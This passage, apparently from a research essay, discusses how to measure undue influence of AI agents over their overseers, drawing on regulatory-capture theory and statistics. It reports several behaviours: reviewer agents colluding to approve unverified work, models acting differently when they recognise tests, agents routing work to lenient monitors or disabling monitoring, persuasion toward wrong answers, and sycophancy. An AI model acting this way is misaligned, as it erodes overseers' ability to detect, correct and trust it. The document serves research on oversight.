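| Reward stops silently | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for each unverified approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
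| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An overseer that keeps approving after its reward stops may still be colluding. The same models followed the rule once their memories were wiped, which shows that the behaviour came from the pair's history.

The results for a replaced partner are zero because the newcomer never approved unverified work without a reward, so the two agents could not both approve. The remaining agent still approved the newcomer's unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the table's order. A pact to approve each other's work would probably have collapsed when the new partner kept rejecting. Two of the models did become less willing to approve, but the behaviour looks more like a habit learned on the job than a pact. Cahyono describes it as a belief that a summary is enough evidence.

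When the reward continued, newcomers also learned to approve. Within five episodes, collusion formed again in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it formed again in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded in all 15 runs in both conditions. Replacing the partner with a different model did not reliably prevent collusion from returning.

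Finally, Cahyono removed the original cause by letting the agents send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluding reviewers could see these faults and accepted the faulty work in only 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases, so they had not agreed to pass bad work. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost points if the answer was a truthful "no". The colluding agents gave 60 answers, none of them a false "yes". They evidently knew when they approved that the evidence was missing, but they did not cover for each other.

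These rates probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono only used pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

### Could role-play or instructions explain the results?

Critics can object that the researchers built the dilemma in both experiments. Few workplaces have a rule that nobody can follow, and Cahyono calls the initial decision to accept summaries a reasonable adaptation. In the peer-preservation tasks, a model that reads about a trusted colleague facing deletion may be acting out the loyal friend from a familiar kind of story.

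Prompts can also produce the behaviour a test is meant to detect. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work by a Google DeepMind team on models that sabotage tasks to preserve themselves. The behaviour almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal, which businesses' prompts almost never stress. Dawn Song, one of the peer-preservation researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

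Song's reply addresses instructions about goals but not role-play, since the collaboration record may be enough to suggest a story about a loyal colleague. The similar treatment of human employees also fits role-play, because that story works equally well when the colleague is human.

Cahyono tested the role of instructions more directly. The agents' prompt told them to maximise their reward while following the rules. After the reward stopped, GPT-6-Luna's collusion was 59% when that instruction was removed and 56% when it was kept. The agents did not need the instruction to keep colluding, although they had learned to collude while it was in force. A collusion probe might not distinguish collusion from shared blind spots either, because it may mostly detect the instruction to collude.

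A better test of role-play would plant the same fault in an ordinary review and vary only the consequence of rejection. Rejection would lead to the author's deletion in one version and the lapse of a software licence in another. If the overseer passed the fault equally often in both, sympathy for a threatened colleague could not be the explanation. If it passed the fault only when the author faced deletion, the experimenter could remove the collaboration record, which suggests a friendship, and see whether the effect remained.

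## When is a measured influence undue?

An AI's influence is undue if it moves an overseer's decisions away from the overseer's purpose. Proof that an AI changed a decision is not enough to show undue influence, because overseers should change their decisions when they get good information, such as a truthful explanation of why an alarming command is safe.

Regulators often have to rely on the industry's knowledge. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) models an agency that can learn about its field only by watching how a firm regulates itself. The more complex the field, the more the outcome favours the firm. But if the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, for fear that the agency will exploit the results. Regulators may therefore have to accept some tilt towards the industry to get its expertise. According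 to Wallach, an earlier chapter by McCarty concludes that a legislature might even prefer an agency sympathetic to the industry.

Wallach doubts the chapter's assumption that firms fully understand the costs they impose on society. The same doubt applies to AI agents, which may not be able to predict what their changes will break.

A regulator can also give way to arguments it doesn't understand. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, models banks that make arguments too complex for the regulator to follow, and a regulator that approves weak banks to avoid admitting its confusion. An experiment that measured only influence could give the same result for this regulator as for one that had learned something true.

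### Counting good and bad changes

Suppose an AI overseer reviews 100 requests from a coding agent, once with the agent's memos and once without. The investigator knows which requests are harmful and can therefore mark each decision as right or wrong:

| | Right with the memo | Wrong with the memo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without the memo** | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| **Wrong without the memo** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
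| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The overseer is right 70% of the time with or without the memos, but 40 of its decisions changed. Placebo runs would show how many of those changes to expect by chance. If that number is small, the memos had a large influence that doesn't show up in average accuracy.

Influence can be harmful even when it produces as many good changes as bad ones. Suppose all 40 changes were from refusal to approval. The memos then prevented needless delays for 20 harmless requests, but they also led to the approval of 20 harmful ones, which could do far more damage than the delays would have.

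An investigator can fill in this table only for an overseer that can decide each case twice. An experiment that randomises across people or cases gives only the difference between the good and bad changes, which here is zero. The Dane County printout, which influenced the judge without detectably changing the error rate, could have had such a mixed effect. With human overseers, researchers can separate good changes from bad ones by controlling whether the AI argues for the right answer.

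### Arguing for the better or the worse option

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did this with a choice between two investment funds. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x, the final values are proportional to

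A: (x − 2) × 0.91  and  B: (x − 6) × 0.97.

Someone investing 100 units gets 89.2 from A and 91.2 from B, each multiplied by the same index growth, so B is better for that person. A is better for anyone investing 66 or less. The right choice doesn't depend on how the index moves or on the person's attitude to risk.

A random draw determined which provider the adviser would promote. Some investors talked to a neutrally presented chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and did not know about its instruction. Others talked to the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. They knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting, and their investors also knew that a bonus was at stake. The share of investors who chose the better fund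 was:

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay people | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professionals | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised this by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The average of the two cases is about 61%, so a study that measured only overall accuracy would have found almost no effect.

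Accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, which makes the chatbot seem better at misleading than at helping. Good advice reduced the share of wrong choices from 36.3% to 12.8%, or by about 65%, while bad advice reduced the share of right choices by 46%. Good advice had the larger effect by this measure, but most investors who received bad advice still chose wrongly.

Among investors for whom B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted A. Greubel and colleagues suspect that many who chose B without advice had simply picked the option with the lower management fee, which happened to be the right choice for them. So the result doesn't show that a chatbot can easily talk people out of a decision they understand.

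Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Investors didn't know which fund the bank wanted them to choose, so they had little basis for discounting any particular recommendation. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explicit disclosure of sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success at steering people towards sponsored products.

The chatbots were more persuasive than lay advisers in both directions. The researchers ran these groups one after another, so this comparison isn't randomised, but adjusting for differences between the participants barely changed the result. The chatbots' lead over professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. GPT-5 mini also rated the AI's conversations as more persuasive than the human ones, but it was judging its own advice, so this is weak evidence about why the chatbots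 did better.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, their partner, either Claude or a human, was randomly assigned to argue for the true or the false answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for true answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for false ones. Human persuaders, who earned money for each success, moved it to 78.0% and 62.4% respectively.

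Claude's success with false answers fell by about 1.6 points per question as the quiz went on, while its success with true answers did not clearly change. People may have learned to distrust Claude after noticing a bad argument. They could not look anything up, whereas someone reviewing an AI agent's work often can.

These experiments measure how easily an adviser can mislead people, but not how often an AI would try. Suppose the neutral chatbot promotes the worse fund in a share q of conversations. Investors do as well with it as without advice when

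87.2 × (1 − q) + 34.4 × q = 63.7,

which gives q ≈ 0.45. Below that, they are better off on average with the chatbot, even though it misleads some of them. To judge whether an agent's overall influence is undue, an investigator must also know how often the agent argues for the wrong decision.

### The same facts without the persuasion

An experimenter can give one group of overseers the AI's full argument and another group only the facts. If the full argument has a larger effect, something besides the facts caused the difference. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Some talked to an AI that tried to change their minds, some read a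 list of the known facts, and some talked to an AI about an unrelated topic.

In the Trump experiment, the AI's arguments lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the Kirk experiment, they lowered it by 6.5 points more. The list lowered belief by only about one point compared with the unrelated conversation.

Those extra 6 points shouldn't be called manipulation. The AI could choose facts relevant to each person's theory, which a fixed list can't do. In the Trump experiment, when little was known about the gunman, it also spent more of its time urging caution and asking what evidence would support the theory. An overseer may be right to be influenced by a good question, even if it adds no facts.

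Facts alone can also mislead. Either investment fund could be promoted truthfully, since each had one lower fee. A ProMarket article on financial regulation describes a form of capture that works this way. Regulators get much of their information from the industry, and what they hear may not represent the wider economy.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how persuasive an AI remains when it mostly sticks to the truth. Participants talked to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and about nine in ten of these theories were false. When GPT-4o argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points. In a separate experiment, where it was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. The instruction reduced the share of plainly false claims from 22.8% to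 5.9%, according to an AI fact-checker. The remaining falsehoods may explain some of the 4.6-point rise, but selective use of true claims probably explains some too.

### Reconsidering after disclosure

If an overseer withdraws a decision after learning how an AI obtained it, the influence probably depended on something the overseer did not know. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The researchers then told the people whose belief the model had raised that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

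This shows that the influence was reversible, but not that disclosure reversed it. In the second conversation, an AI was also trying to change people's minds, which may be why belief ended up lower than before the experiment.

A cleaner test would tell the reviewer how the AI had made its case and add no counterarguments. The experimenter should make a similar disclosure about honest arguments, because a reviewer who learns that an agent's developer trained it to win approvals may withdraw good decisions as readily as bad ones. That would show general suspicion, not that the original influence was undue. With an AI overseer, the experimenter can add the disclosure to the recorded transcript and rerun the decision.

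### When there is no agreed right answer

Suppose a company forbids its AI agents from sending "customer data" to outsiders. An agent wants to give a contractor some usage logs with the names removed, and argues that the logs no longer count as customer data. The overseer would have refused, but the argument persuades it to approve. Rerunning the case without the argument can show that the argument changed the decision, but not which reading of the rule is correct.

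One benchmark is the rule's purpose. If the company wrote the rule to protect customers' privacy, the investigator can ask whether anyone could identify customers from the logs. But people often disagree about the purpose too. In the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under a law on food, drugs and cosmetics. In Carpenter and Moss's book, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argues that capture by the tobacco industry explains opposition to this move. Wallach replies that every former chief counsel of the agency opposed it, and that the law would apparently have required a complete ban on tobacco because nobody could show that tobacco was safe. Appealing to the public interest doesn't settle such disputes. Carpenter and Moss describe two ways to measure it, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but don't choose between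 them.

An investigator could instead give the case to an independent panel that has had no contact with the agent. If most members would refuse the request, the agent's argument moved the overseer away from the panel's judgement. But a panel that never reads the argument may miss a good point, and one that does read it may be swayed in the same way as the overseer. Experts also disagree with each other. Law graduates who compared AI-written legal arguments disagreed on 80 of 180 pairs. If a panel splits six to four, it is hard to call an overseer's change from one view to the other an error.

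Another possible test is considered endorsement, meaning whether the overseer still supports its decision after hearing the other side and having time to think. This respects the overseer's own judgement, but people can endorse an influence that misled them. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. They gave these ratings before learning of the deception, so they had not yet heard the other side.

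More time and information may not help if the influence has changed what the overseer wants. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) models capture as a shift in the regulator's preferences, separate from any effect of incentives or information. Such a regulator would sincerely endorse its decisions. With an AI overseer, the investigator can avoid this problem by giving the best arguments for both readings to a fresh copy that has never dealt with the agent, and asking for its judgment. The copy may still be susceptible to the same kinds of argument as the original.

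An independent panel that hears both sides is probably the best of these benchmarks for a contested rule, because its members don't have to defend an earlier decision. Investigators should choose their benchmark before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick one to make the influence look undue or acceptable.

### Weak or strong capture?

Undue influence is weak capture if the oversight is still worth having, and strong capture if it is not. To tell which, an investigator has to measure how much harm the overseer prevents with and without the AI's input, and the resources the reviews use.

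In the invented example of 100 requests, suppose 40 are harmful. The overseer blocks 35 of these without the memos and 15 with them. It also wrongly refuses 25 harmless requests without the memos and 5 with them. If each harmful request would do $100 of damage and each wrongful refusal costs $10, the reviews are worth this much before running costs:

- without the memos: 35 × $100 − 25 × $10 = $3,250;
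- with the memos: 15 × $100 − 5 × $10 = $1,450.

The memos therefore cause a loss of $1,800. If the reviews cost $1,000 to run, the company is still $450 better off with them than without them, so the capture is weak. If they cost $2,000, the company would save $550 by ending them, so the capture is strong. The influence and the loss are the same in both cases.

Weak capture can still be worth fighting. Another ProMarket article argues that regulators should aim for the greatest net benefit, not just for benefits that exceed costs. In the example, withholding the memos would gain the company $1,800 even when the capture is weak.

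Capture also counts as strong when replacing the regulator would be better than keeping it. Carpenter and Moss suggest that replacement may be a better remedy than deregulation when an industry has weakened its regulator. Replacing a government agency is slow and expensive, but a company can often switch to another AI overseer cheaply, after testing it on the same requests and memos. Even a small loss from capture could then justify replacement, so an AI overseer could count as strongly captured while still preventing far more harm than it causes.

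## Do experimental results hold once the system is deployed?

An experiment can measure an AI's influence correctly and still give the wrong figure for deployment. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and overseers change as they get used to an AI. In deployment, an agent may be able to choose who reviews its work. If developers train the next model on the overseers' approvals, the influence can also affect the comparison group and even the measure of success.

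### Tests that models recognise

Suppose that in real use an AI overseer approves 70% of an agent's requests when it reads the agent's memo and 50% when it doesn't. When it recognises a test, it distrusts the memo and approves 42% with it and 40% without. The memo's influence is then 20 points in real use but only 2 points in a recognised test. If the overseer recognises 80% of the test runs, the experimenter will measure

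0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points.

Placebo runs would not reveal the problem, because the overseer can recognise those as tests too.

This ability, evaluation awareness, is growing. According to OpenAI's system card of November 2026, the safety report published with the release, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, tracks how easily monitors could catch them misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Experimenters often read a model's reasoning to find out whether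 it suspected a test, and they will learn less this way if models reveal less in their reasoning.

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found that six models respected warnings less often in an OpenAI safety test than in similar situations from real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better in tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the real cases came from anonymised Codex logs, and success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, depending on the model. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

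Models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed they were being tested. Models that correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack. A confusing case could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied the prompt. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right objective raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it substantially.

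OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that its test cases only roughly matched real ones, but that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for comparing models. But an experiment on influence has to measure the size of an effect, and an overseer's wrong guess about its situation could badly distort that measurement. For example, an AI overseer that thinks it is being tested for resistance to persuasion might reject a truthful memo that it would normally accept.

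Mentioning a test may be enough to change how some models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task. The line gave a clue about what the benchmark measured, which may explain why it had more effect than Hsu and Arnesen's statement.

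A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal features that responded to artificial scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so evaluation awareness explained only part of its improvement. Suppressing these features is probably the most direct check available, but it requires access to the model's activations.

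The best solution so far is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release. When they asked GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests, it flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests.

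Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated across three releases (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions did better than that assumption for eight. The simulation did worst at predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for the answer. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software.

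Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the files and services they worked with may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra help, the simulated runs fooled an AI judge 11.6% of the time. When it had the original transcript, the code from the date of the original run, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, they fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that newer models may notice inconsistencies that older ones missed, so developers have to keep repeating this check.

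Testing an AI overseer that only reads text requires no simulated tools. An investigator could copy live requests to a second instance of the overseer, delete the memo from a random half, and record the decisions without acting on them. The copied requests would differ little from the overseer's ordinary work, apart from the missing memo. The investigator should also keep the original conversation format, because fixed examples can understate self-attribution bias.

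### First impressions and long exposure

Even if its cases are perfectly realistic, a short trial shows only how people respond to an AI that is new to them. Anthropic's testers, for example, became much less likely to stop dangerous commands as a session went on. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes like this.

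Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Let Y(past, now) be the average outcome of a decision, where "past" is 1 if the person had the algorithm's advice on every earlier case and 0 if they never had it, and "now" is 1 if they have it on the current case. The effects are:

- the global effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which compares having the advice all along with never having it;
- the immediate effect, Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), which is the effect of getting the advice for the first time;
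- the habituation effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), which compares experienced users with first-time users;
- the skilling effect, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), which compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it.

Suppose four groups of reviewers are each on their 101st case. Those who have never had an AI's advice are right 70% of the time, and those getting it for the first time are right 80%. Those who have had it all along are right only 66% of the time, because they have stopped checking, and those who have just lost it are right 62%. The immediate effect is +10 points and the habituation effect is −14, which add up to a global effect of −4. The skilling effect is −8, so the reviewers have become worse at working alone. A one-day trial would have found a clear benefit, even though long-term use makes reviewers less accurate. The same four comparisons measure influence if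 the outcome is the share of requests that reviewers approve.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. The experimenter randomly assigns some people to have the advice throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop having it at staggered times. At any point, the experimenter can then estimate habituation by comparing long-term users with new starters, the immediate effect by comparing new starters with people who have never had the advice, and skilling by comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who have never had it.

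The drawback is that the trial divides people among many schedules. With 50 points in time there are 100 schedules, so it needs at least 100 people, and each comparison uses only some of them. If reviewers are scarce, a simpler trial in which each person always or never has the advice estimates the global effect more precisely, but it can't show how much of that effect is habituation.

Tossing a coin for each case is a common alternative, but it gives a biased answer when people respond to past exposure. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people come to rely on the algorithm, and the probability that they agree with it is

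q₀ + β_Z Z + β_S S Z,

where q₀ is their agreement without advice, Z is 1 if they have advice now, and S is their past exposure on a scale from 0 to 1, with recent cases counting more. Let q₀ be 50%, β_Z 10 points and β_S 20 points. If people always have the advice, S approaches 1 and agreement reaches 80%, so the advice adds 30 points. In a coin-toss trial S averages 0.5, agreement with advice is 70%, and the trial finds an effect of only 20 points. If people instead grew tired of the advice and β_S were negative, the trial would overstate the effect of permanent use.

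Raji and Liu raised the same worry about the Dane County trial. Imai and colleagues found no carry-over there, but acknowledged that their test may have lacked the power to detect it.

An AI overseer can become habituated only if it keeps a memory between cases, as Cahyono's reviewers did. An investigator could save such an overseer's memory after it reviews 100 cases with an agent's memos, and again after it reviews the same 100 without them. Rerunning one new case from both saved states, with and without a memo, would give all four effects for the same overseer, which is impossible with a person.

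Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If a developer updates the agent halfway through, a change in the reviewers' decisions could come from habituation or from the new version.

### Agents that pick their own overseer

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided who would review what. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) let the agents decide what to report for review. They gave four open-weight models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to a monitor, along with tasks that invited misbehaviour, such as mathematics problems with a planted hint. GPT-5 then read each session and identified the cases that warranted a report. When using the tools was optional, the models made only about 16% as many reports as there were warranted cases.

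When the instructions required or rewarded using the tools, the models made enough reports to show which monitors they preferred. Most models strongly favoured an AI monitor over a human one. In another version, where they could choose between an AI and a junior, senior or lead human monitor, they mostly chose the AI or the junior human, rarely the senior one and almost never the lead. The tool descriptions differed only in the monitors' names.

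Golchin and Wetter conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. The models said instead that an AI was more efficient and that a minor matter did not need a human's time. Golchin and Wetter call these justifications confabulated because the tool descriptions did not mention efficiency. But the descriptions did not mention leniency either, so the models must have inferred either quality from the names. The models' stated reason also fits a common workplace expectation that people take small problems to junior staff first. A version of the experiment that gave each monitor a record of past verdicts, and made them all equally quick and cheap to use, would separate the two explanations.

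The models' descriptions of their own misbehaviour suggest more clearly that they were avoiding scrutiny. In one high-severity case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported its misbehaviour but rated it low-severity. The paper's headline finding that models never report high-severity misbehaviour therefore probably refers to the models' own severity ratings.

Whatever the motive, an agent that chooses its overseer makes it hard to compare overseers. Suppose a strict overseer approves 90% of routine requests and 30% of risky ones, while a lenient overseer approves 95% and 70%. An agent with 500 requests of each kind sends 400 risky and 100 routine requests to the lenient overseer and the rest to the strict one. The lenient overseer approves 375 of its 500 requests (75%) and the strict one 390 of its 500 (78%), so the lenient overseer looks stricter. With random assignment, the approval rates would have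 been about 83% for the lenient overseer and 60% for the strict one.

By choosing which overseer reviewed each request, the agent also obtained approval for 310 risky requests, compared with the 250 expected under random assignment. It did not change either overseer's mind about any request, so an investigator who deleted its memos and reran the decisions with the same overseers would find no influence. To detect the influence, the investigator would have to rerun each request with a randomly chosen overseer.

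A further problem is that an agent that can switch off monitoring determines which cases anyone reviews. In a version of Golchin and Wetter's experiment with an AI and a human monitor, the first tool a model chose did not work until the third attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro disabled monitoring in 47% of these runs, while Kimi K2.6 did so in at most 3%.

The simplest remedy is to take the choice of reviewer away from the agent, as Gujarat did with its polluting plants and their auditors. If a company wants agents to choose, for example to find a reviewer with the right expertise, it can randomise which requests let the agent choose. The difference in approval rates between the two groups then measures the effect of choosing.

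### No untouched comparison group

An ordinary randomised experiment assumes that treating one overseer doesn't affect another. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Wang and Baiocchi allow interference between one person's decisions, but they assume that nobody's decisions depend on what other people in the trial have seen. This second assumption fails if reviewers talk to one another or consult a shared record of past cases.

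Suppose two AI overseers read each other's recent decisions as precedents. An agent's memo raises an overseer's approval rate by 20 points. If the other overseer sees memos, its extra approvals become precedents and raise the rate by another 10 points:

| | Other overseer sees no memos | Other overseer sees memos |
|---|---|---|
| **This overseer sees no memos** | 50% | 60% |
| **This overseer sees memos** | 70% | 80% |

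Suppose an experimenter gives memos to overseer A but not to overseer B. A approves 70% and B approves 60%, so the measured effect is 10 percentage points. Giving memos to both would raise approval from 50% to 80%, an effect of 30 points. The trial understates the effect because A has already influenced B, the comparison overseer, to some extent. Collecting more decisions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Yao and colleagues showed, by relabelling past cases, that precedents can matter a great deal.

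Experimenters can deal with this by randomising whole groups of overseers that have no contact with each other. With AI overseers, they can run two copies of the system, one with memos and one without, each with its own record of precedents. If both copies handle the same stream of requests, the difference between them includes the memos' direct effect and their effect through precedents.

Separating the overseers is not enough if a developer trains the next model on their approvals. Suppose overseers who read memos approve more code that looks tidy but is poorly tested, and the developer rewards the agent for every approval. The next version of the agent will write more code of that kind, and overseers who have never seen a memo will receive it too, so the memos will have affected both groups. Comparing the groups would still show how the memos affect decisions about the new code, but not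 how the memos changed the code itself.

The developer could measure that effect by training two versions of the agent, one on approvals given with memos and one on approvals given without them. This is expensive for a large model, though a smaller one might show the direction of the effect. If the old agent is still available, the developer could check more cheaply by having independent reviewers compare its work with the new agent's on the same tasks. But this would not separate the effect of the memos from the effects of everything else that changed between versions.

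### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

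OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its reviews. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

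Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users, and it did better than the old one. The company's standard tests also generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Despite these vague impressions, OpenAI released the update because the test results were good and users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

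The A/B test was probably right about whether users liked the new version, but its measures of success were a problem. In such tests OpenAI looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model can improve all of these by flattering people, and training had already rewarded this model for good ratings. A larger test with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without fixing this problem.

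The same thing could happen with an AI agent and its reviewers. If a company trains the agent to win approvals and then judges it by its approval rate, any undue influence over the reviewers will look like better work. The company needs a measure that the agent can't improve by pleasing reviewers, such as whether the software still works a month later. The repeat pollution readings in Gujarat served this purpose because plants and their auditors had no control over them. Planted faults can also serve this purpose, as long as the agent doesn't learn which ones are planted.

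OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases based on expert impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also considered an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People may tire of flattery after a few weeks, so that change should catch some of what the A/B test missed. But long-term satisfaction still depends on users' own ratings, and a model could also raise those by gradually changing what users want from it.

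## What does a finding of no influence prove, and who can check it?

A finding of no influence shows that any influence was probably too small for the experiment to detect, or of a kind that its method would miss. To judge how much the finding rules out, readers need to know how many independent cases the experimenters tested and whether the same method detects a deliberately planted influence. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the companies that build and run the models control most of what a check would require.

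### How small an effect can an experiment detect?

The statistical power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose an experimenter shows an agent's memo to an AI overseer in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The number of cases needed in each half is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

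where p₀ and p₁ are the approval rates without and with the memo, 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 cases in each half. Detecting a one-point rise takes about 39,000, even though one point would mean 1,000 extra approvals in every 100,000 requests. With only 100 cases in each half, the experiment would miss the five-point rise about nine times in ten.

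A null result is hard to interpret without its confidence interval. If the overseer approves 50% of 400 requests without the memo and 51% of another 400 with it, the difference is far from significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 8 percentage points. An experimenter who wants to claim that a memo has no meaningful influence should decide beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter, such as two points in either direction, and collect enough cases for the whole interval to fall within that range.

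A test on an AI overseer needs fewer cases because the overseer can decide each one both with and without the memo. If the memo turns refusals into approvals in 7.5% of cases and approvals into refusals in 2.5%, about 310 cases, each decided twice, are enough to detect the five-point rise in the approval rate. More cases are needed if the overseer often changes its verdict by chance.

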